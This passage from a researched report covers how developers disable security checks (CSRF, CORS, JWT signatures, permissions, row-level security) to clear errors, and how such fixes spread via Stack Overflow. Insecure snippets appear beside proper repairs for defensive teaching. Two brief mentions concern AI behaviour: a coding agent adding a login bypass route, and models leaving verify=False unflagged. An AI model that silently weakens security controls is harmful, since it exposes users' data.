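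The echo was the most widespread of these mistakes by main domain, though it looks fairly rare by subdomain. A few companies with huge numbers of subdomains probably account for much of the difference. The count includes echoes with and without credentials allowed, and an echo without credentials exposes no more than the wildcard does.

Only some of these settings look like attempts to stop an error by disabling a control. A page opened from a local file has the origin `null`, so a developer may add `null` to the allowed origins to stop the error. Any website can produce the same `null` origin by loading its script in a sandboxed frame. The faulty name checks, however, are mostly failed attempts at the proper fix. They accept every legitimate origin, so the developer sees no error when testing them. Chen and colleagues put much of the blame on the header's one-origin limit, which forces developers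 to write these checks themselves. The standard once allowed a list of origins, but browsers never supported it.

They also found 7,444 subdomains, about 1.5%, that sent the wildcard and allowed credentials. Browsers refuse that combination, so a page that needed cookies would still have failed even though the developers had loosened the control.

These numbers are eight years old and describe popular websites. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, measured several kinds of security fault on 500,000 popular domains and on 24.8 million hosts from Common Crawl, a much broader archive of the web. Estimates from the popular domains were on average 30% too low for the wider web. The bias may well be different for CORS, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2018 percentages to websites in general.

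### How a CSRF token works

A forged request can do damage even if the attacker never sees the reply. Suppose the finished invoicing application has a form for choosing the bank account that receives payments. An attacker puts a copy of the form on `evil.example`, fills in their own account, and adds a script that submits the form as soon as the page opens. If the browser attaches the visitor's session cookie, the server receives what looks like an ordinary request from a logged-in customer.

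A CSRF token gives the server a way to tell the difference:

1. When the customer opens the real form, the server generates a random token and stores it in the customer's session or in a cookie.
2. The server puts a matching token in a hidden field of the form.
3. The customer submits the form, and the browser sends the hidden field along with the cookies.
4. The server compares the tokens. If the one in the form is missing or wrong, it returns a 403 error.

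The attacker's page can make the browser submit a form, but it doesn't have the token. The same-origin policy prevents the page from reading the token from the real form, unless the server has a CORS rule that is too permissive.

A legitimate request can easily arrive without a valid token. The programmer may have left the hidden field out of the form, or the session may have expired while the page was open. Scripts are a frequent cause because a `fetch` call sends only the fields and headers its author included. In the localhost example, the API doesn't generate the page, so it has no form to put a token in. The server can't distinguish these requests from forgeries, so it rejects them all with a 403.

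Web frameworks make the check easy to remove:

| Framework | Disabling fix | What it affects | Proper repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring (Java) | `csrf().disable()` | Every request that the security configuration covers | Give the front end a readable token and return it in a header |
| Django (Python) | `@csrf_exempt` | One view | Put `{% csrf_token %}` in the form, or send an `X-CSRFToken` header |
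| Rails (Ruby) | `skip_before_action :verify_authenticity_token` | One controller and any that inherit from it | Use Rails' form helpers, or send an `X-CSRF-Token` header |

For an ordinary form, the proper repair is about as short as the disabling fix. It takes more work when the page and the API have different origins. If the invoicing API uses Django, it can return the token in the body of a normal response, because the list of allowed origins already keeps other sites from reading it. The page then sends the token with each change:

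```
fetch("http://localhost:8000/api/invoices", {
  method: "POST",
  credentials: "include",
  headers: { "Content-Type": "application/json", "X-CSRFToken": token },
  body: JSON.stringify(invoice)
})
```

The developer also has to add `X-CSRFToken` to the API's `Access-Control-Allow-Headers`, or the preflight will fail. Django checks the `Origin` header of such requests as well, so the developer needs to add `http://localhost:3000` to `CSRF_TRUSTED_ORIGINS`. Someone who sends the token but forgets either of these changes will get another error and may think sending the token was a mistake.

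Django's test client skips CSRF checks by default. To test the protection, a developer can create the client with `enforce_csrf_checks=True`, log in, and post an invoice without a token. The API should return a 403.

### When an application can do without it

A server can drop CSRF protection for a request if the server accepts only credentials that the browser doesn't attach automatically. The usual example is a bearer token, a secret that the page's own script adds to each request in an `Authorization` header. A script on `evil.example` can send a request to the same API, but it has no token to put in the header. Calls from another company's server may not need CSRF protection either. For example, a payment company's server doesn't send a user's cookie when it reports a completed payment. If it signs its messages, the receiving view can check the signature and use `@csrf_exempt`.

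Applications that use cookie sessions still need CSRF protection. Moving a bearer token into a cookie reintroduces the risk, because the browser will then attach it to requests automatically. Browsers also send saved HTTP passwords and TLS client certificates automatically. If a route accepts either a bearer token or a session cookie, an attacker can rely on the cookie. An internal server with no login is exposed too, because it treats anyone on the network as authorized, and the attacker's request comes from an employee's browser.

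Accepting only JSON does not reliably protect an API from cross-site request forgery, though developers sometimes argue that it does because JSON requests normally trigger a preflight. Chen and colleagues describe applications that lost this defence when Chrome introduced a function that could send JSON to other origins without a preflight. A server that reads the body as JSON without checking its declared type is open to an even simpler attack, since a page can send the same JSON labelled as plain text.

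`SameSite` cookies are a useful second defence, but they don't stop requests from a compromised subdomain. Browsers also still send a `Lax` cookie when a visitor follows a link from another site, which is enough for an attack if the application changes data in response to a GET request.

### Spring applications that turned it off

Islam, Rahaman and colleagues (2020), in *Coding Practices and Recommendations of Spring Security for Enterprise Applications*, read the source code of 28 popular Spring applications on GitHub and found that 17 had disabled CSRF protection. Spring enables it by default, so someone had deliberately turned it off in each of the 17. Six of the eight real products had disabled it, compared with 11 of the 20 demonstrations, although Islam and colleagues write that bad practices were generally more frequent in the demonstrations. The numbers are too small for this difference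 to mean much.

Some of the 17 applications may not be vulnerable. Islam and colleagues note that disabling CSRF protection can be harmless when an application uses bearer tokens, but they don't report how many of the 17 relied on session cookies. At least 14 of the 28 applications issued JSON Web Tokens, which front ends often send as bearer tokens, so the exception could cover a fair number of the 17.

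The researchers infer from how Spring works why developers turn off CSRF protection, but they don't show what went wrong in any of the 17 applications. In their account, a JavaScript front end needs to read the token to return it, but Spring marks the token's cookie `HttpOnly`, which hides it from scripts. Requests then fail, and developers turn off the protection to get rid of the errors. This explanation is plausible, and *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (Meng, Nagy and colleagues, 2017) had already reported accepted Stack Overflow answers that recommended turning off the protection for Spring login errors.

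The closest thing to a stated reason came from a developer who had left out the `state` parameter, a random value that prevents CSRF when a user logs in through another service. When the researchers pointed this out, the developer agreed that adding it would prevent the attack but said the project was only a simple demonstration.

Islam and colleagues recommend keeping CSRF protection on and making the token readable by JavaScript with `CookieCsrfTokenRepository.withHttpOnlyFalse()`. (Since version 6, Spring Security has also masked tokens by default, so a JavaScript front end needs further configuration.) Their argument that the same-origin policy will keep scripts from other domains away from the cookie is wrong for any script that the page itself loads, such as an advertising script, because it runs with the page's own origin. The fix is still sound, because a hostile script inside the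 page could send requests as the user anyway, and the session cookie can remain `HttpOnly`.

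## Widening permissions and weakening login checks

Permission errors are often less helpful than CORS errors, which usually identify the missing header, or certificate errors, which at least identify the check that failed. A program may report "Permission denied" without showing which rule blocked the request, which account was involved or which right that account lacked.

### Guessing at the rule

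In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou describe a user who couldn't download a video from a server running vsftpd, a file-transfer program. The log contained only "550 Permission Denied". The administrator gave every account full rights to the file, then made the user its owner, then removed a setting that restricted which users could connect. None of these changes worked, and two of them opened the server to more people. The cause was a setting called `deny_file`, which blocks files whose names match a pattern, and the administrator only needed to change that pattern.

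Trial and error of this kind tends to end with too much access, because administrators try something broader each time the request fails and stop once it succeeds, even if the last change granted more than the request needed. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, adds that users rarely report excess access.

The researchers also studied how five widely used server programs log refusals. With default settings, the share of places in the code that refuse access without logging anything ranged from 14.1% in vsftpd to 64.7% in NFS-Ganesha, a file-sharing server. Many of the existing messages left out important facts. For example, the database PostgreSQL may report "permission denied for table" and the table's name without showing which of its 12 kinds of privilege the user lacked. The web server Apache can produce the same generic code for a blocked address and a blocked type of request.

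A vague message makes sense on a page that strangers can see, since the details could help an attacker, but this reason doesn't apply to a log that only administrators read. Shen and colleagues found that the missing details were usually available in the same function as the check, so programmers could have logged them with little effort.

### An upload directory that the web server can't read

Suppose Alice runs a photo site on a Linux machine that she shares with other people. Visitors who request `cat.jpg` get a 403 error. Apache's log reports that it couldn't open the file "because search permissions are missing on a component of the path". This is one of Apache's better messages, but it doesn't identify the component. Alice lists the permissions along the whole path:

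```
$ namei -l /srv/site/uploads/cat.jpg
drwxr-xr-x root  root  /
drwxr-xr-x root  root  srv
drwxr-xr-x alice alice site
drwxr-x--- alice alice uploads
-rw-r--r-- alice alice cat.jpg
```

After the first character, each line has three characters for the owner's rights, three for the group's and three for everyone else's. The letters stand for read, write and execute, and a dash marks a missing right. Each set of three also has a one-digit form, which is the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. The `uploads` directory therefore has mode 750.

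| Digit | Whose rights | Mode 750 | Mode 777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The owner, `alice` | 7 = 4 + 2 + 1: read, write, execute | 7: read, write, execute |
| Second | Members of the group `alice` | 5 = 4 + 1: read, execute | 7: read, write, execute |
| Third | Every other account | 0: nothing | 7: read, write, execute |

Read permission on a directory lets an account list the file names, and execute permission lets it reach the files inside. An account needs both write and execute permission to add, rename or delete files.

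Apache runs as `www-data`, which is neither the owner nor in the group, so the third digit applies. It can pass through the directories above `uploads` and has permission to read `cat.jpg`. The only permission it lacks is execute on `uploads`.

`chmod 777` grants that right, but it also lets every account on the machine add, replace and delete photos. An intruder who had taken over an unrelated program on the machine could put a file in the directory. If Apache runs scripts from there, the intruder could run code through the website.

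A smaller change, `chmod o+x`, adds only execute, but still adds it for every account. Since the photo files are readable by everyone, the closed directory was all that kept the machine's other users away from them. Alice can give the right to Apache's account alone:

```
setfacl -m u:www-data:--x /srv/site/uploads
```

Apache would need more permissions if it also had to list the directory or save new photos there. *Common Issues*, a help page from the hosting company DeluxHost, gives the `www-data` group read, write and execute permissions on an upload directory. That suits a server that saves uploads, but Alice's server only reads them.

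She can then test the repair with three commands:

```
sudo -u www-data cat /srv/site/uploads/cat.jpg > /dev/null
sudo -u www-data touch /srv/site/uploads/new.jpg
sudo -u nobody cat /srv/site/uploads/cat.jpg > /dev/null
```

The first should succeed, and the other two should fail with "Permission denied". After `chmod 777`, all three would succeed.

People who search for Apache's message often find commands that grant much broader permissions. In *Stumped by a lab*, a post on the Linux Foundation's forum, someone doing a training exercise responded to the same message by giving every account execute permission on the root directory and on everything under `/web`. Doing this to a whole directory tree also marks ordinary files as programs that anyone may run.

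When Apache can't open a file even though the file permissions are correct, the cause may be SELinux, a second set of access rules on many Linux systems. According to Red Hat's *Fixing Problems*, the system checks ordinary permissions first, and SELinux may deny access without logging the denial. In *Apache returns permission denied on all requests*, a thread on the hosting company Linode's site, a reply suggested either disabling SELinux or learning to reconfigure it. The original poster disabled it and reported that everything worked. Red Hat describes a way to stop enforcing the rules for one process, which at least leaves them on for the rest of the machine.

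### One action or all of them

Cloud permissions involve the same choice. Suppose a small program on AWS reads a price list from S3, Amazon's file storage, and gets an error that it is not authorized to perform `s3:GetObject`. This message is more useful than "Permission denied" because it names the action, and usually the file as well. The developer can copy both into a policy:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
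  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-shop/prices.csv"
}
```

The program can now read that one file. A developer in a hurry might write this instead:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The first asterisk covers every S3 action, including deleting files and changing who can see them. The second covers every S3 resource in the account. An attacker who took control of the price-list program could use all this access, unless another policy explicitly denied it.

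The wildcard is tempting because a program may need several permissions, and the developer may discover them one error at a time. After the developer allows `s3:GetObject`, the program might still fail because it needs permission to decrypt the file. S3 can also return "access denied" when the file doesn't exist, if the program lacks permission to list the files in that storage area. A developer who has misspelled a file name may therefore spend hours trying to fix permissions.

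*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) describes granting `s3:*` and narrowing it later as a common but risky workaround, since the narrowing is easy to skip.

CloudFix, a repair tool, uses a language model to rewrite faulty policies. The user has to supply a list of requests that the policy must allow and another of requests it must deny. A logic solver tests each rewritten policy against both lists, and the tool tries again if any result is wrong. A policy that allowed everything would fail on the second list, but the solver can't catch an excess permission that the second list doesn't cover.

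### How often administrators grant too much

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined cases from online forums and mailing lists. Shen and colleagues report that administrators resolved 38.1% of them with insecure changes that granted too much access. Many of these mistakes resulted from trial and error, which the paper attributes largely to inadequate feedback from the software.

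The 38.1% is a share of publicly discussed problems. An administrator who spots the missing permission at once has no reason to post about it, so the sample probably overrepresents difficult cases. The rate for all permission errors could well be lower.

If poor feedback is the cause, better messages should reduce the mistakes. Shen and colleagues built SecLog to test this. It analyses a server program's source code to find places where the program refuses access, then identifies what a log message there should contain. In the vsftpd case, the improved message names `deny_file`. Across ten server programs, SecLog produced 380 new log statements and added information to 550 existing ones. The researchers sent 114 of these to the programs' developers, who had accepted 70 by publication.

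The researchers then gave 32 system administrators six real access problems from vsftpd and PostgreSQL. Participants made 27 insecure fixes with the original logs and only one with the improved logs. Average diagnosis time was also 64.2% lower with the improved logs.

### Choosing among fixes that work

Even an administrator who knows which rule blocked a request may choose a bad way to change it. Multiview, the same group's second tool, works out several possible changes and shows what each would allow:

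1. In a copy of the system, it turns access checks off and on and repeats the blocked request, to find the rules responsible.
2. It loosens those rules in different ways, for example by changing who may have access, what they may reach or what they may do.
3. Among the changes that work, it discards any that clearly grants more than another.
4. It replays other requests to show who else would gain or lose access under each remaining change.

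The first step is a good use of a disabled control. Turning the check off lets the tool locate the problem, and doing this in a copy keeps the live system protected.

Shen and colleagues tested Multiview with 11 professionals and 9 graduate students. Each participant worked on five problems, some with Multiview's report and some without it, and could search the web. A security expert judged their fixes. The overall rate of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% to 2.0%, and average diagnosis time fell by 62.0%. Shen (2022), in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis*, gives the results for each problem, with ten people in each group:

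| Cause of the denial | Insecure fixes without the report | Insecure fixes with it |
|---|---|---|
| User in the wrong Unix group | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Server can't pass through a directory | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| User in the wrong group in the server's settings | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| User's address blocked by mistake | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rules combined with the wrong logical operators | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

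The rate of insecure fixes without the report depended heavily on the problem, so the 44% average is weak evidence about administrators in general. Nobody made an insecure fix on the first problem, which Shen describes as simple.

In the problem with the most mistakes, a student volunteer needed to see one year's graduate applications. Four participants added her to the admissions officers' group, which also had access to financial records. Two others let every student see the applications. Only one participant who used the report made an insecure fix, also by adding her to the officers' group, after ignoring the part that showed the consequences.

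The directory problem was much like Alice's. Three participants searched for Apache's message about missing search permissions, then copied commands from forums that gave every user execute permission throughout the path. The message already included the missing permission, so better logging won't prevent every such mistake. Adding the directory and the account to the message might have helped, because participants would have had less reason to search.

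Multiview didn't diagnose 23 of 112 real cases, and an administrator still has to decide which of its suggestions suits the organization. The user study was small, and its participants weren't working on a live system with people waiting for access. But the improvement was large, and it didn't slow the participants down.

### Excess permissions in serverless applications

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) measured excess permissions in 789 finished open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions without the developer managing a server. The paper's tool compared the permissions each application's policy granted with those its code appeared to need.

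By this measure, 47.7% of the applications had permissions they didn't need. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. The averages were 683 and 2.4, but a few wildcards can raise an average enormously, so the medians better describe a typical application.

Wildcards for actions appeared in 184 applications, and 10 of those allowed every action on every AWS service. Wildcards for resources appeared in 630. Most developers wrote a single policy for the whole application, so each function received every permission that any function needed. In one task-management application, the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

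The tool probably overstates the excess somewhat, because it can miss calls made through third-party libraries. When the researchers tested reduced policies on a few applications, one function broke for this reason.

Like other studies of finished code, this one doesn't show how many of the excess permissions were added to get rid of an error. Its case studies suggest other causes as well. One application had permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never used, and another gave its running functions permissions meant for deployment tools.

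### Skipping a login check

Login errors are often just as hard to trace. Suppose Alice also maintains an invoicing application. When a customer logs in, a separate login service issues a signed token containing the customer's ID. The application checks the token on every request. One day it starts rejecting valid customers because the token names its intended application, or "audience", and nobody has told the invoicing code which name to expect. In Python, with the PyJWT library, Alice can fix the error in either of these ways:

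```
# Disabling fix
jwt.decode(token, options={"verify_signature": False})

# Proper repair
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["RS256"], audience="invoices")
```

The first line still reads the customer's ID from the token, so the right invoices appear. But the signature was the only proof that the login service had issued the token. Without that check, anyone can write a token containing another customer's ID. In PyJWT, the same option also turns off the expiry and audience checks by default. To test the repair, Alice can change the ID inside a valid token and confirm that the application rejects the altered token.

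Another shortcut is a fixed test account. If the login service doesn't work on a developer's laptop, the developer may add a line that accepts a particular name and password without contacting the service. The coding agent behind the Supabase bypass route described earlier did much the same. The account is deployed with the rest of the code, so anyone who learns or guesses the password can use it on the public site. A safer approach is to create an ordinary user in the test database and run a substitute login service on the laptop. The application's own checks then stay on, and the test user doesn't exist on the public site.

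### Switching off row-level security

Some web applications let the browser query the database directly, through a service such as Supabase. The page includes a key that any visitor can copy, so the key can't protect the data. The database has to restrict access with row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may read or change.

If a developer turns on row-level security in PostgreSQL, the database that Supabase uses, but writes no rules, ordinary users can't see any rows. An invoice page comes up empty without an error, and saving an invoice fails with the error `new row violates row-level security policy`. The developer can make both problems disappear by turning row-level security off for the table, but this may let anyone with the public key read and change every customer's invoices.

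The proper repair is to write the missing rules. This one lets logged-in customers read their own invoices:

```
create policy "read own invoices" on invoices
  for select to authenticated
  using (owner_id = auth.uid());
```

The function `auth.uid()` returns the ID of the logged-in user. Saving an invoice needs a similar rule for inserting rows. If the application asks the database to return the saved row, saving needs the reading rule too, and without it the database gives the same error about the new row. A developer who has written a correct insertion rule may conclude that it is too strict and replace its condition with `true`, which allows every insert. Row-level security is still on, so a tool that checks only whether it is on will find nothing wrong.

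To test the rules, the developer can log in as a second customer and request the first customer's invoices, then repeat the request with only the public key. Neither request should return the first customer's invoices.

Weak access rules can expose a website's database. Lovable is a service that generates websites with AI. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, insufficient row-level security in versions up to 15 April 2025 let attackers read or write to the generated sites' database tables without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025), from the security company Positive Technologies, puts the number of exposed applications at more than 170.

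Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Customers may be responsible under Lovable's terms, but those who have never heard of row-level security are unlikely to check its rules.

The record documents insufficient policies but doesn't show that an error prompted them. Each site's change history might show whether someone loosened the rules to make missing data appear.

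## How insecure fixes spread through Stack Overflow

Three participants in the Multiview study fixed a directory problem with commands copied from a forum. Programmers often look for help on forums too, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that opened in 2008, became one of their main sources. The site keeps old threads online, so an answer that turns off a security check can keep reaching people for years.

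### From an error to an accepted answer

In a thread called "Spring security logout call", a programmer asked for help with an application built on the Java framework Spring. A reply suggested adding `csrf().disable()`. According to Meng and colleagues, the programmer accepted this answer, said it had solved the issue, and added, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default".

With CSRF protection on, Spring requires a token in logout requests, so the right fix was probably to send one. But once the error was gone, the programmer had no obvious reason to keep looking for a better fix.

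On Stack Overflow, the person who asked the question chooses which answer to accept, and the site marks that answer with a tick. The tick shows later readers only that the fix worked for the asker, who may not be able to judge whether the security control still blocks illegitimate requests.

The writer of a Stack Overflow answer earns 10 reputation points for each vote in its favour, which gives people a reason to post answers that quickly get programs working. Users need 15 points to vote for a post but 125 to vote against one, so a security specialist who joins the site to object to a dangerous answer can't vote it down at first.

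Most later readers find a thread by searching for the error it discusses. One developer interviewed for *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, by Bai, Akgul and Mazurek, described typing questions into Google, "and that normally provides me with Stack Overflow". Some readers paste code from the thread into their own programs, and some repost it as an answer to someone else's question.

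### What Meng and colleagues found in Java threads

To study security advice about Java, Meng and colleagues collected 22,195 threads containing the words "Java" and "security". They removed duplicates, threads without an accepted answer, and questions that other users had voted down. They then kept only threads containing the words "public" and "class", which usually indicate Java code, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. This left 503 threads from 2008 to 2016. (A 2017 draft of the paper had 497.)

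The researchers read each thread in full, including the comments and unaccepted answers, and tried to work out what the programmer was building. One researcher examined about 150 threads for vulnerabilities, a second checked the results, and a professor of computer security helped settle disagreements. They left out answers that might have been insecure when there was too little context to be sure.

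They found 17 threads with insecure advice:

| Topic | Threads examined | Threads with insecure advice | What the advice did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRF protection in Spring | 12 | 5 | Turned the protection off |
| TLS certificates | 10 | 9 | Accepted every certificate, every host name or both |
| Password storage | 6 | 3 | Used MD5 or SHA-1, which are too weak for passwords |

The first two rows are disabling fixes. The third is weak cryptography, which means using a method attackers can break. This is a different kind of mistake because a weak method usually runs without an error, and the programmer hasn't switched off a check to remove one.

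The 17 threads are a small part of the 503, but most of the others were about topics such as how to configure Spring, where disabling a control may never have come up. Only five of the 12 CSRF threads described a failing program, and in all five the accepted answer was to turn the protection off. Some of those applications may not have needed the protection, but the logout thread suggests that at least one programmer hadn't considered whether it was needed.

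Meng and colleagues count 22 threads about TLS elsewhere in the paper, but don't explain how they arrived at the 10 in the table. Six of the 22 concerned programs that couldn't find a valid certificate for a server, an error much like the one in the download script at the start. The accepted answer disabled verification in only two of those six. The rate for people with that error may therefore be closer to a third than to nine in ten, although six threads are too few to settle it.

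By August 2017, the 17 threads had 622,922 views, an average of about 36,600 each. These counts don't show how many people used the code.

One thread, "Trusting all certificates using HttpClient over HTTPS", contains the remark about "only ever pointing to one server" that Georgiev and colleagues had criticized in 2012. Another developer defended the same fix as "a quick solution for debugging purposes only" and said they wouldn't use it in production, but someone else warned that such code often ends up there anyway. A reader who copied the code at the top without reading the whole discussion might not have learned about the danger.

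New users can also have trouble posting warnings. In another thread, a user with no reputation pointed out that trusting all certificates is very dangerous. A user with 6,300 reputation points replied, "Once you have sufficient reputation, you will be able to comment". Meng and colleagues call this cyberbullying, but the reply closely resembles a stock message that Stack Overflow's reviewers left when newcomers posted comments as answers, so it may have been routine moderation. If so, the problem was the site's rules, which gave the newcomer no proper place to post the warning.

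### Votes, ticks and reputation

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the better answers rise to the top, as a reader who knows little about security might hope. They used a larger set of Java answers, posted between 2008 and 2017.

The researchers extracted 25,855 pieces of code that seemed to use security functions. That was too many to read, so they used a tool that finds duplicated code and read only the 8,690 pieces that appeared on the site more than once in similar form. After discarding irrelevant code, they had 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

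| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average views | 18,713 | 36,508 |
| Average score from votes | 5 | 14 |
| Accepted by the asker | 297 | 239 |
| Posted by users with at least 20,000 points | 46 | 26 |

About 45% of all the answers were insecure, and the share was about the same among accepted answers, so acceptance didn't help readers choose a secure one. Answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points did a little better, at 36% insecure, but there were only 72 of them. Overall, users who posted secure code had higher reputations on average, but the researchers describe the difference as negligible.

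Insecure answers had nearly three times as many points on average as secure ones. This doesn't show that voters preferred an insecure answer to a secure one in the same thread, because the averages combine different topics, and common errors attract more visitors, who cast more votes. If fixes that disable security controls tend to appear under common errors, they will score highly even if voters pay no attention to security. Either way, a high score is poor evidence that an answer is safe.

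The share of insecure answers varied by topic. Of the 505 answers about TLS, 355 (70%) were insecure. If each answer counts under only one topic, 289 of the other 924 (31%) were insecure.

All the insecure code outside the TLS category was weak cryptography, such as short keys, outdated hash functions and predictable random numbers. The TLS category also included disabled checks. Fischer and colleagues counted a TLS answer as insecure if it accepted every host name, trusted every certificate or carried on after a certificate error, but also if it allowed old versions of TLS or weak encryption methods. The 70% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these TLS answers that turned off a check.

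The figure also covers only duplicated code, which isn't typical of the whole site. Each group of similar insecure pieces had an average of 3.8 copies, compared with 3.0 for secure code. Fischer and colleagues found that people posted duplicates because others kept asking the same questions, or because they wanted to answer more questions by reusing code. The points system rewards this. Several matching answers may look like independent confirmation to a reader, even when one person wrote them all.

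### Copies in Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues looked for the same kinds of code outside the site. They started with every Stack Overflow thread about Android up to March 2016 and extracted about 4,000 snippets that used security functions. Reviewers labelled 1,360 snippets from answers by hand, and a program trained on those labels classified the rest.

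The hand-labelled set included 431 pieces of TLS code, and the reviewers rated 277 of them insecure. Of these, 156 contained an empty trust manager, and another 42 replaced the host-name check with one that always returns true. Every custom trust manager in the set was empty, so none served a legitimate purpose, such as accepting only a company's own certificate.

The researchers then searched 1,305,820 free-standing Android apps from Google Play for the code. They converted each piece into a graph of how its instructions depend on one another and looked for nearly identical graphs in the apps. To count as a match, the app's code also had to contain the same fixed values and call the same security functions.

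Of the apps studied, 15.4% contained security code from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those had at least one insecure snippet. That comes to 196,403 apps, or about 15% of the total. This figure combines disabled checks with weak cryptography, so it isn't the share of apps that accepted false certificates.

The search also can't show where a developer got the code. This matters most for empty trust managers. An empty method has no instructions to put in a graph, so Fischer and colleagues compared only the methods' names, which Java sets. An empty trust manager will therefore match whether the developer copied it from Stack Overflow, found it on a blog or left the method blank after a code editor created it. It may also have come from an outside library, as did many of the faulty checks that Yang and colleagues later found in apps.

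The study is good evidence that the insecure code on Stack Overflow was also common in apps, but weaker evidence that Stack Overflow was the source, especially for the simplest fixes that disable security controls.

### Why developers reuse the code

In an experiment for *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar and colleagues assigned developers different sources of information and compared the code they wrote. According to Bai and colleagues' summary of the results, Stack Overflow was easier to use than the official documentation but more likely to lead to insecure code. Because the researchers assigned the sources, the difference is unlikely to be due to careless developers preferring Stack Overflow.

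Bai and colleagues wanted to know what developers were thinking when they reused such code. They identified insecure code on Stack Overflow, then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects with closely matching code. They sent the developers about 2,250 survey invitations that didn't mention security, received 133 completed surveys and interviewed 15 of the respondents.

This study covered only code with weak cryptography, such as fixed encryption keys, so none of the developers had disabled a check. Their reasons may still apply to people who disable checks, but someone trying to get rid of an error is probably in more of a hurry than someone adding encryption to a project.

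In one survey question, the researchers asked developers how they judge the quality of code from forums. Of the 104 who gave a usable answer, 20 said they cared only about whether the code worked. One wrote, "I try them out, if they work, I use them." Others looked for good coding style, read through the logic or wrote tests. Sixteen relied on feedback from other users, including eight who mentioned votes, though votes show little about security.

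Few of these methods would reliably catch a disabled check. An empty trust manager is short and easy to follow, and it passes any test that connects to the right server. A developer who reads it carefully will notice the problem only if they know what the code is supposed to do.

The researchers asked the 15 developers they interviewed how the insecure code had got into their projects. Eight said they hadn't made security a priority, four said they didn't know enough to judge the code, and five blamed an outside source such as Stack Overflow or a book. Some thought security was, or should be, someone else's job. These explanations overlap, since a developer who doesn't understand a piece of code has more reason to copy it.

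What people said they normally did differed from what they had done in these projects. Of the 43 open-source developers in the survey who used security code from Stack Overflow, 36 described some way of checking it. But of the 12 interviewees who said they had used forums for the project in question, only four claimed to have considered security when they did so. Seventeen survey respondents said they rarely or never copied code directly, although the researchers had found them through matching code. Some matches may have been wrong or a colleague's work, but people may also be reluctant to admit copying.

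None of the interviewees had heard about the weakness before the researchers told them. Afterwards, two fixed it, one deleted the project, one closed their GitHub account and 11 did nothing. Some of the projects were coursework or for personal use, so doing nothing was sometimes reasonable. Still, informing a developer often isn't enough to get the code changed.

The study has no comparison group of developers who avoided insecure code, and only about 6% of those invited took part. It lists plausible reasons, but its numbers are too uncertain to show which is most common.

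### Warnings, better answers and old answers

The site also contained a lot of good advice. Fischer and colleagues found more secure answers than insecure ones in their 2019 study. Meng and colleagues describe a thread in which a programmer asked for Java code that would trust every certificate. The accepted answer instead gave a proper fix, explaining how to create and load a file containing only the certificate the program needed.

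The larger studies may undercount this kind of help because they label only the code in an answer. An answer that shows an empty trust manager under the words "for local testing only" would still count as insecure. That seems too harsh on the person who wrote it, but reasonable as a measure of what spreads, because readers can easily copy the code without the warning.

Age excuses some insecure answers more than others. In the 2019 study, the researchers marked code as insecure if it allowed TLS versions before 1.1. Java's standard library gained support for version 1.1 only in 2011, so an ordinary answer from 2009 could hardly have met that requirement. Expert advice on hash functions has also changed. But accepting every certificate was never safe, so an old answer that recommends it for general use was already wrong when it was posted.

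Bai and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others, which found that 58.4% of obsolete Stack Overflow answers, across all subjects, were probably already obsolete when posted. Few of the obsolete answers were ever updated.

All these figures describe Stack Overflow as it was roughly a decade ago. In the 2019 study, at least 41% of the security answers from each year were insecure, so the site showed no clear improvement up to 2017. Users may since have edited, deleted or voted down many of the insecure answers. A fair recheck would label the current versions of the same answers. But correcting an answer doesn't fix programs that already contain the old code, and language models may have been trained on copies of the site made before the correction.

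## What language models answer to programming questions

Many programmers now ask a language model about their errors instead of searching for an old thread. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, cite a 2024 Stack Overflow survey in which 76.7% of professional developers used AI tools or planned to. A Stack Overflow thread shows other people's objections next to an answer, but a model's answer comes without them, so any warning has to come from the model.

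A model can leave a developer with a weakened security control in several ways, and the evidence for each is different:

| Behaviour | Example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a disabling fix | Asked about `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`, the model suggests `verify=False` | No rate, because none of the studies below starts from an error message |
| Leaving a disabling fix in place | Asked about something else in a script that contains `verify=False`, the model doesn't mention the setting | How often older models warned about vulnerable code of all kinds |
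| Writing an insecure setting with a comment to change it later | Asked for a new API, the model writes a CORS wildcard and a note to restrict it in production | How often some insecure settings appear, but not how often a comment comes with them |

### Leaving a disabled check in place

In their answers to the stray `%0A` question described earlier, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all ignored `verify=False`. The corrected line in Sajadi and colleagues' paper still contains the setting, so a programmer who pasted it in would have working code that doesn't check certificates.

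To measure how often models give warnings, Sajadi and colleagues collected Stack Overflow questions about Python and JavaScript from 2015 to 2024 that didn't mention security. CodeQL found vulnerabilities in the code of 4,935 questions, and the researchers chose 300 of these. In half of the 300, a Stack Overflow user had pointed out a security problem in an answer or comment. In the other half nobody had, and the researchers rewrote the code, for example by renaming variables, to make the models less likely to recognize it from their training data.

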